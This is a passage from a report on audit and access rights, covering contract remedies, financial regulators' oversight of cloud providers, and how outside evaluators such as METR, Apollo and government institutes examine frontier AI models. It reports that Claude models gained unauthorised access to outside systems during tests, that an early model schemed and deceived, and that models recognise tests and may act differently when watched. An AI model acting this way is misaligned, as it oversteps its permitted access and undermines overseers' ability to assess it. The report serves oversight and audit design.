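The customer wants the audit itself, and a court can order the supplier to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English and American courts treat this remedy as exceptional and normally grant it only where damages would be inadequate. Audit rights may easily meet that condition. In a 2015 English case on The National Archives' site, the seller of a group of companies had a contractual right to see the group's books and records, and the judge thought it "self-evident" that damages would not be suitable. The seller had formally asked for the documents in June 2014, so even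 a claimant with a good argument could wait many months.

The wording of the clause is a bigger obstacle, as *118 Data Resource v IDS Data Services* (2014) showed. 118 owned a database of business contacts and licensed it to IDS, a competitor. 118 was therefore in the position of a software vendor auditing a customer, but the court's reasoning also applies to audits of suppliers.

The audit clause, quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, let a representative of 118 enter any premises where IDS used the database, after reasonable notice. The purpose was "ascertaining that the provisions of this Agreement are being complied with". In late 2013, 118 learned that IDS had broken the agreement by sublicensing part of the database to Thomson Directories. It also suspected, but could not prove, that IDS had sublicensed more records than the agreement allowed. IDS refused to let 118's representative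 in, and 118 applied for summary judgment, a way of winning without a trial when the other side has no real defence.

The High Court dismissed the application for two reasons, according to the legal magazine Counsel. First, 118 had not shown clearly enough that the clause let it enter for its intended purposes. Second, 118 wanted to examine commercially sensitive information, and it was unclear what its representative could do once inside. The clause gave a right to enter but did not mention reading or copying files or questioning staff.

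A court order has to specify exactly what a company must do, because a company that disobeys it can be in contempt of court. IDS also had a legitimate interest in keeping its other business from a competitor. The decision may still seem harsh, because a right to enter a building is of little use if the visitor can't look at anything. But the court did not hold that audit clauses are unenforceable in general, and 118 could still have tried to prove its case at a full trial.

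*Access denied* (2015), by the law firm CMS, concludes that audit rights and their purposes must be unambiguous and not unreasonably wide. The advice against wide rights may surprise customers, since a broad clause looks stronger. The UK government's model schedule would probably do better in court than 118's clause, because it lists the purposes of an audit and the access the supplier must give. A contract that merely repeated DORA's phrase "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" could be hard to enforce, at least in an English court.

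An earlier English case went better for the customer. Thales was supplying a tram operating system to Transport for Greater Manchester, and asked for more time and money. The customer used the contract's audit provisions to demand documents about these claims, and in 2012 the High Court ordered Thales to hand over documents. CMS notes that the decision depended largely on the facts and the contract's wording. Still, customers can probably enforce a right to documents more easily than a right to inspect, because a court can describe a set of documents more precisely than it can describe what an inspector may do inside a building.

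American courts have given less guidance. Minnesota settled its suit over the Intoxilyzer code, and Mars and Oracle ended theirs before the court ruled on what Oracle's auditors could demand.

### Termination

Termination is the strongest remedy in a contract, and it can work. Cornwall Council outsourced services to BT Cornwall, which built up a backlog in 2014 that lasted well into 2015. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *It's good to write* explains that the council deducted service credits from its monthly payments until the credits amounted to a "material breach" under the contract. BT Cornwall asked the High Court to stop the council from terminating, but lost in December 2015.

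The council could point to missed targets and a threshold both sides had agreed on. A refused audit is harder to classify as a material breach, because the supplier can argue that it offered other evidence or that the request was too broad. A customer that terminates without good grounds may have to pay damages. A contract can reduce this risk by stating that an unjustified refusal counts as a material breach.

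Leaving may still cost the customer more than the audit would save. If a customer expects an audit to save it £1 million but moving to another supplier would cost £20 million, the supplier can make the same estimate and will conclude that a threat to leave is a bluff. Many banks are in this position with the suppliers of their critical functions. A threat to give the next contract to a competitor is more believable because the customer can keep the system it already uses, but it only works if there is a suitable competitor.

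### Liability for false statements

A supplier that refuses an audit usually still has to describe its controls. If it lies about them to the US government, it may be liable under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives the supplier's employees a reason to report problems an auditor might never see.

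For example, defence contractors score their own security. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to settle for $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

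Georgia Tech, which does defence research, paid $875,000 that September to settle a case that two former members of its cybersecurity team had brought. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts multiple such settlements by companies in 2025. Most cases settle, so courts have had few chances to decide which security failures matter enough to make a claim for payment false.

The case against the former Accenture manager accused of misleading assessors goes further because it is criminal and targets an individual. A grand jury charged her with major government fraud, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. The alleged conduct ran from March 2020 to November 2021. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026)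 lists the Army, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs among the contractor's cloud customers.

According to ClearanceJobs (2025), prosecutors say she ignored repeated warnings, including from a colleague and an outside firm, that the platform did not meet the requirements. She has pleaded not guilty, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a verdict. If the allegations are true, the assessors did not find the problem even though they had the right to examine the platform, and the government learned of it only because an internal review led Accenture to come forward years after the assessments.

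These laws punish false statements but not silence. A supplier that refuses to describe its controls, or describes them vaguely, takes less legal risk than one that makes specific claims. Microsoft's security plan for the Pentagon, for instance, mentioned escorts but not whom they were escorting. A customer can partly close this gap by requiring specific written statements at regular intervals. The supplier must then tell the truth, lie or openly break the contract. The False Claims Act protects only the US government, so a private customer would have to sue for fraud or misrepresentation.

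### Why financial regulators took their own powers

Contract rights also protect each customer separately, but the failure of one large cloud provider could affect hundreds of banks at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, had monitored cloud providers since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few of them could threaten financial stability without "greater direct regulatory oversight", according to HM Treasury (2024). Later EU figures, cited by the law firm Pillsbury, support the concern, as problems at third parties caused nearly a third of the major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025.

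The EU addresses this problem in DORA. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which technology suppliers are critical, and one of the authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each supplier. They chose the first 19 in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Accenture, as well as the data company Bloomberg, the data-centre operator Equinix and the telecoms company Orange.

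The lead overseer can demand information, open an investigation and inspect the provider's premises. If the provider does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total, which is more than any bank could easily get from a supplier that refused an audit.

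The overseer has less power over what happens after an inspection. It issues recommendations, which a provider may reject if it explains why. The daily penalty applies to withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not to rejecting a recommendation. The overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation, and as a last resort national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That would hurt the banks as well as the provider, so a regulator's threat to order it may be only slightly more credible than a single bank's threat to leave.

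Geography also restricts inspections. DORA lets the overseer inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. Non-EU providers must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation, but their main engineering teams and technical records may be outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though DORA's list of third-party providers includes some EU subsidiaries.

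The authorities planned their first full cycle of oversight for 2026. Each provider has a joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and national supervisors. The team assesses the provider's risks and plans its work, then carries out examinations and follows up on any recommendations, according to the European Banking Authority's web page *DORA oversight*. By the end of 2025, the authorities had set up the teams and drafted plans for 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a completed examination, a recommendation to a provider or a penalty, though some examinations may have taken place in private.

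Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for the list in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there was no timetable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list. A supplier can apply for designation by paying a €50,000 fee, and the authorities must reply within six months. A company might volunteer because it thinks official oversight would reassure the banks it wants as customers.

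### The UK's critical third parties

Britain's rules for critical third parties came into force in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. The first designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle subsidiaries, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only those of their services that matter to the whole financial system.

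The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority share oversight of the providers. According to the law firm Linklaters, providers must assess their own compliance and attend a review meeting every year. They must also report incidents and test how they would cope with severe disruption. If the regulators doubt what a provider tells them, they can require a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

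| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Providers designated | 19, since November 2025 | 9, since July 2026 |
| Regular evidence | Risk assessment by a joint examination team | Provider's yearly self-assessment and review meeting |
| Closer examination | Investigations and inspections | Investigations and reviews by outside experts |
| Sanctions | Daily penalties for refusing access; supervisors can make firms stop using a service | Public censure; limits or a ban on serving financial firms |
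| Public findings by early December 2026 | None | None |

The UK regulators can make binding rules for suppliers and give them directions, whereas the EU overseer can only recommend changes. But routine UK oversight starts with suppliers' self-assessments, and self-reported evidence proved unreliable for tagging bills and defence contractors' security scores. How well UK oversight works will therefore depend largely on how often the regulators check the self-assessments.

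Regulators are still deciding how to pay for this work and are asking for views until 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged the Treasury to designate major AI providers. None of the nine designated so far is a specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft both develop AI models.

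On the public evidence, neither regime has yet produced more than contract rights did. Auditors acting jointly for groups of banks completed audits of AWS in 2022, 2023 and 2024 under the banks' own contracts, while the regulators have so far announced lists, teams and plans. The comparison is early, particularly for the UK, where oversight began less than five months ago. The banks have not published their findings, so outsiders can compare activity but not results.

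The new powers are most likely to help with getting detailed information from slow providers, where banks' contracts have been weakest. But a bank can't use the overseer's powers itself, and both regimes leave it responsible for managing its own suppliers. If an overseer obtains the missing information but can't share it, the banks' auditors will still have to ask for it under their contracts.

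## What access outside evaluators of frontier models get today

Financial regulators do not yet oversee any specialist AI developer, so outsiders examine frontier models mostly under voluntary agreements with the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are usually one-off contracts with terms that are rarely public, and that labs can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

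### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for the government. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. CAISI can test models before and after release, according to CIO Dive. Early access is valuable because a lab can still fix a model or hold it back before customers depend on it, an advantage FedRAMP lost with Microsoft's GCC High.

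Taxpayers fund CAISI, so it doesn't rely on fees from the labs, but it still needs their consent to test their models. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which usually aren't legally enforceable. The government has said little publicly about how long CAISI gets with each model or whether a lab can stop it from publishing a result.

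Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) mentions reports that the labs will supply versions of their models with the guardrails disabled. This account is second-hand, but CAISI would have good reason to ask for such versions. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have given a correct explanation without it.

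The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government body, has had model versions like this since at least 2025. In September of that year, OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, non-public details of their design, and models without the usual safeguards. AISI used these to look for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

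Other promises to AISI are vaguer. In a memorandum with the UK government, Google DeepMind agreed to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models", which could mean anything from early use of a model to access to its weights. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement for sharing data and publishing jointly. Joint publication presumably gives the company some say over the wording. AISI does publish unwelcome news, though, including an incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges.

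### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has disclosed an unusual amount about its access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of two Claude models sabotaging their users or Anthropic. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR still had to take many answers on trust, and warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

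In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public evidence METR could use publicly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, so readers can tell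 whether those conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

METR is funded by donations and does not charge labs for its evaluations. The labs do give it access and "tokens", meaning free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR therefore has less to lose from a harsh finding than an assessor like Kratos, which Microsoft paid, but a lab could still decline to work with it again. In return for access, METR keeps labs' information confidential. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

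METR's reviews have still been critical. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

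Anthropic has also found problems while preparing evidence for METR. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside partner had built the tests involved in all four incidents, so involving outsiders can also create risks.

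Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their users or developers. In 2025 it advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo got early versions of that model shortly before its release in February 2026 and gave no formal assessment. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which it had too little time to run.

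### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page report in August 2026 on the risks from its models between February and July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided the argument for that rating into eight claims. Several were about the models, for instance that they were unlikely to have strong abilities they concealed, and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. Others were about what would happen if those claims were wrong. Anthropic argued that its safeguards, such as monitoring the models' work inside the company, would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. It also listed ways it might be mistaken,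 including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but none to its conclusions.

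METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the low rating affects how long the rating will last. Safeguards that keep the risk low may also work for a somewhat more capable model. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement weakens the case for the rating, and a lab that releases several models a year would need to repeat the assessment often.

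The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish this conclusion, but readers can't check it against the examples.

METR's access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues saw the examples that Anthropic's staff had chosen for an internal document, but could not search the monitoring records for others. The British officials who visited Huawei in 2018 would have been in a similar position if they had left after the company's presentation, before anyone queried the live database.

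### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a much deeper arrangement, which the reviewers had not had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where the company gave them equipment and workspace, and they can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Pentagon's contract auditors have a similar arrangement at Boeing, where they work permanently, but Anthropic can presumably end METR's.

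*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing its conclusions on safety. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted information.

Anthropic also set out what it expects of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy, as well. Accenture presumably charges for its time, so it may have more reason than METR to keep Anthropic happy.

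METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Publicly, Anthropic said "significantly", "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested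 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate but left readers with the wrong impression of how close the figure was to two.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason when the subject is how to speed up AI research and competitors would read the report. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

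METR published everything it had written in October, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It published much less of its evidence in November, when Anthropic had no such veto, probably because it had seen far more material worth withholding. Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to check, especially where the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

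### What each depth of access can show

Black-box tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures in that time. More tests help only if they resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that evaluators can't assume the model will behave the same way.

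Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the classic argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An evaluator with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for dangerous inputs instead of guessing at them. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which may bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed, and study its internal computations for signs of why it gave an answer. Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the lab's own test results.

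White-box methods allow experiments that an outside evaluator with black-box access cannot run. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found internal signals related to the model recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

The main objection to white-box access is the risk of theft. Weights are the most valuable thing a lab owns, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. Casper and colleagues suggested that evaluators could work on the lab's premises, or run experiments through an interface that returns results without releasing the weights. METR's team at Anthropic now works on the premises, but employee-like access may not include the weights, which labs protect even from many of their own staff. None of the accounts above of work by METR, Apollo or the government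 institutes mentions a closed lab handing over its weights.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model as sold | How often it fails on the tests they choose | Rare failures, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| Chain of thought | Some of the model's reasons, and whether it noticed a test | Anything that influenced the model but that it didn't write down |
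| Weights and internal computations | Dangerous inputs, hidden abilities and internal warning signs | How the lab uses and monitors the model, and computations nobody can yet interpret |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | Whether the lab's claims about its safeguards are true | Incidents the lab never recorded or chose not to share |

Evaluators can learn different things from each of these kinds of access, and getting one does not automatically give them the others. In its October review, METR relied entirely on an internal document and found a weakness in monitoring that an evaluator with only the weights would not have seen.

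Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a whole company, including how it uses models internally, secures them and makes decisions about safety. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe the first level as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading labs to reach soon, the auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

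On this scale, METR's employee-like access probably exceeds the first level in some respects, but METR is still far from being able to rule out deception. The scale would help readers of an audit because two "independent evaluations" may involve very different amounts of checking, as two clean SOC 2 reports can.

An audit of an AI system can become misleading within days if the lab updates the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change. They would also have auditors disclose their financial ties to labs, and would stop labs from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper's case for access is still consistent with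 what METR found once it could compare Anthropic's public and private reports.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that could force a developer to give outsiders access to a model. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. The law presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not itself require the developer to hire an outside evaluator.

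The Code of Practice, which labs can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter requires labs to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to the labs' own tests. A lab may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the lab looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few organisations like METR.

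Under the code, evaluators should also get adequate time and information, including, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought, its internal computations and a version with few safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A lab that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can try to show compliance in another way.

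The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the EU market. These powers are stronger than those DORA's overseer has over a cloud provider.

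The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the office had apparently announced no fines or compulsory evaluations, though it may be settling matters informally. It will need experts before it can examine a model in depth, and METR already provides it with technical assistance.

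American law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can truthfully report that none were. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

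The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is also a set of promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but did not agree on deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open who decides when testing is appropriate, so a lab that turned an evaluator away could argue that it had kept its promise.

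## What contracts for buying AI require

Labs usually decide whether to give an evaluator access, but a customer can make access a condition of buying the model. US federal agencies have some of the most detailed rules for this. The rules now let many agencies test the models they use, but give them no right to audit the lab or examine a model's weights.

### The White House memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to buy technology. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out what they must request when they buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The memo carries out an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so it concerns whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, not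 whether it could, for example, help someone build a weapon.

Agencies must ask for the model's acceptable use policy, user guides, and a model, system or data card, which summarises details such as how the developer trained and tested the model. They must also ask for a way to report biased or untruthful outputs, but a general email inbox is enough. Labs already publish much of this, so these requests give agencies little new information.

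An agency can ask for more if its planned use warrants it, for instance if the public will use the model. It might request the standing instructions the vendor gives the model, a list of what the filters block, or the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. All of this information comes from the vendor, and the memo does not require agencies to run tests or hire an auditor. It also advises them to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights".

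Many agencies buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the lab trained them. Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the lab is willing to cooperate.

The memo is firmer about remedies. Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. This wording might also help in a False Claims Act case, where the government has to show that a false statement mattered to its decision to pay. A court would probably still consider whether the agency kept paying after it learned that the statement was false.

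M-26-04 applies to new purchases and, where practicable, to existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its buyers in an acquisition letter that May. The memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### How the GSA's clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole government, went further in March 2026 by drafting a clause that would let the government test models itself. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the government run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The supplier would have to provide the tools and interfaces.

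Such tests would cover the filters and instructions around the model. The government could also keep its benchmarks secret, which would make it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass them. The draft did not specify whether the government could publish the results.

The supplier also had to hand over documents on request, including descriptions of how the system made decisions, its known biases and the methods used to test for bias. But the draft required only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a supplier could have told an agency that the document it wanted did not exist. That may have been true of the diagrams FedRAMP wanted from Microsoft.

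Suppliers objected to the draft, and GSA published a revised version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted that the revision's duties still had to reach every company in the model's supply chain, including some that had not signed the main contract.

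GSA (2026) was open for comment until 3 August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics. They objected to the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, among other things.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes much of the wording. The table compares the final clause with the March draft.

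| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own tests | Supplier must provide the tools | Supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Up to 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Supplier answers for all of them | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |

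The government therefore gained more freedom to stop using a model, but a supplier's promise to help test it became weaker. If a supplier failed to deliver a working test interface, the agency would have to show that the supplier didn't try hard enough.

### What an agency can do under the final clause

The clause lets the government test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. An agency could use it for serious safety testing, such as checking whether prompts can make a model leak confidential files. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the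 final text left less room for political misuse than the drafts had.

The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. So a supplier whose standard terms ban testing could not use them to stop the government from running its benchmarks.

To let an agency test a replacement model, the supplier must also make reasonable efforts to offer access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that if another company controls when the old model shuts down, the supplier need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it becomes available.

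Suppliers must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes it less truthful. The government may therefore use a weakened model before it is told. If a supplier changes a model on 1 March and first notices the damage on 30 April, it has until 7 May to report it, and by then the government will have used the weakened model for just over two months.

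For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps and the sources the system retrieved. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That description is accurate, because a record of what an agent did doesn't show why it did it. The duty also covers only the steps the system records, so the summary may omit much of what the agent did if the supplier logs little.

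None of these terms gives an agency access to the inside of the model or the lab. GSA's March draft provided for neither third-party audits nor access to model weights, and the published accounts of the final clause mention neither. An agency could presumably hire specialists to run its tests, since the draft let authorised government contractors use the system, but they would have only black-box access.

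The flow-down may miss some labs. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this approach. If a cloud provider runs a lab's model on its own machines and the lab never receives the government's data, the clause may bind the cloud provider but not the lab. The provider could let an agency test the model, but only the lab could answer some questions about training.

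The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's purchasing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come. By early December 2026 it had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time to judge whether agencies will use their right to test. Canada's unused audit clause suggests that including the right in every contract does not guarantee that agencies will use it.

### European model clauses

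Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems several years before ChatGPT was released. They separate three kinds of information. The supplier must explain the system's purpose, the data it uses and the choices made in developing it. The supplier must also help the city explain individual decisions to the people affected. The city can demand technical details, such as source code, only for an audit or when it needs them to explain a decision.

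This is a sensible compromise for software that decides which parking fines to review, for example, because an auditor can see the code when there is a reason to and the supplier doesn't have to publish it. Access to the code would be less useful for a frontier model, because an auditor can learn little about the model's behaviour from its code without the weights.

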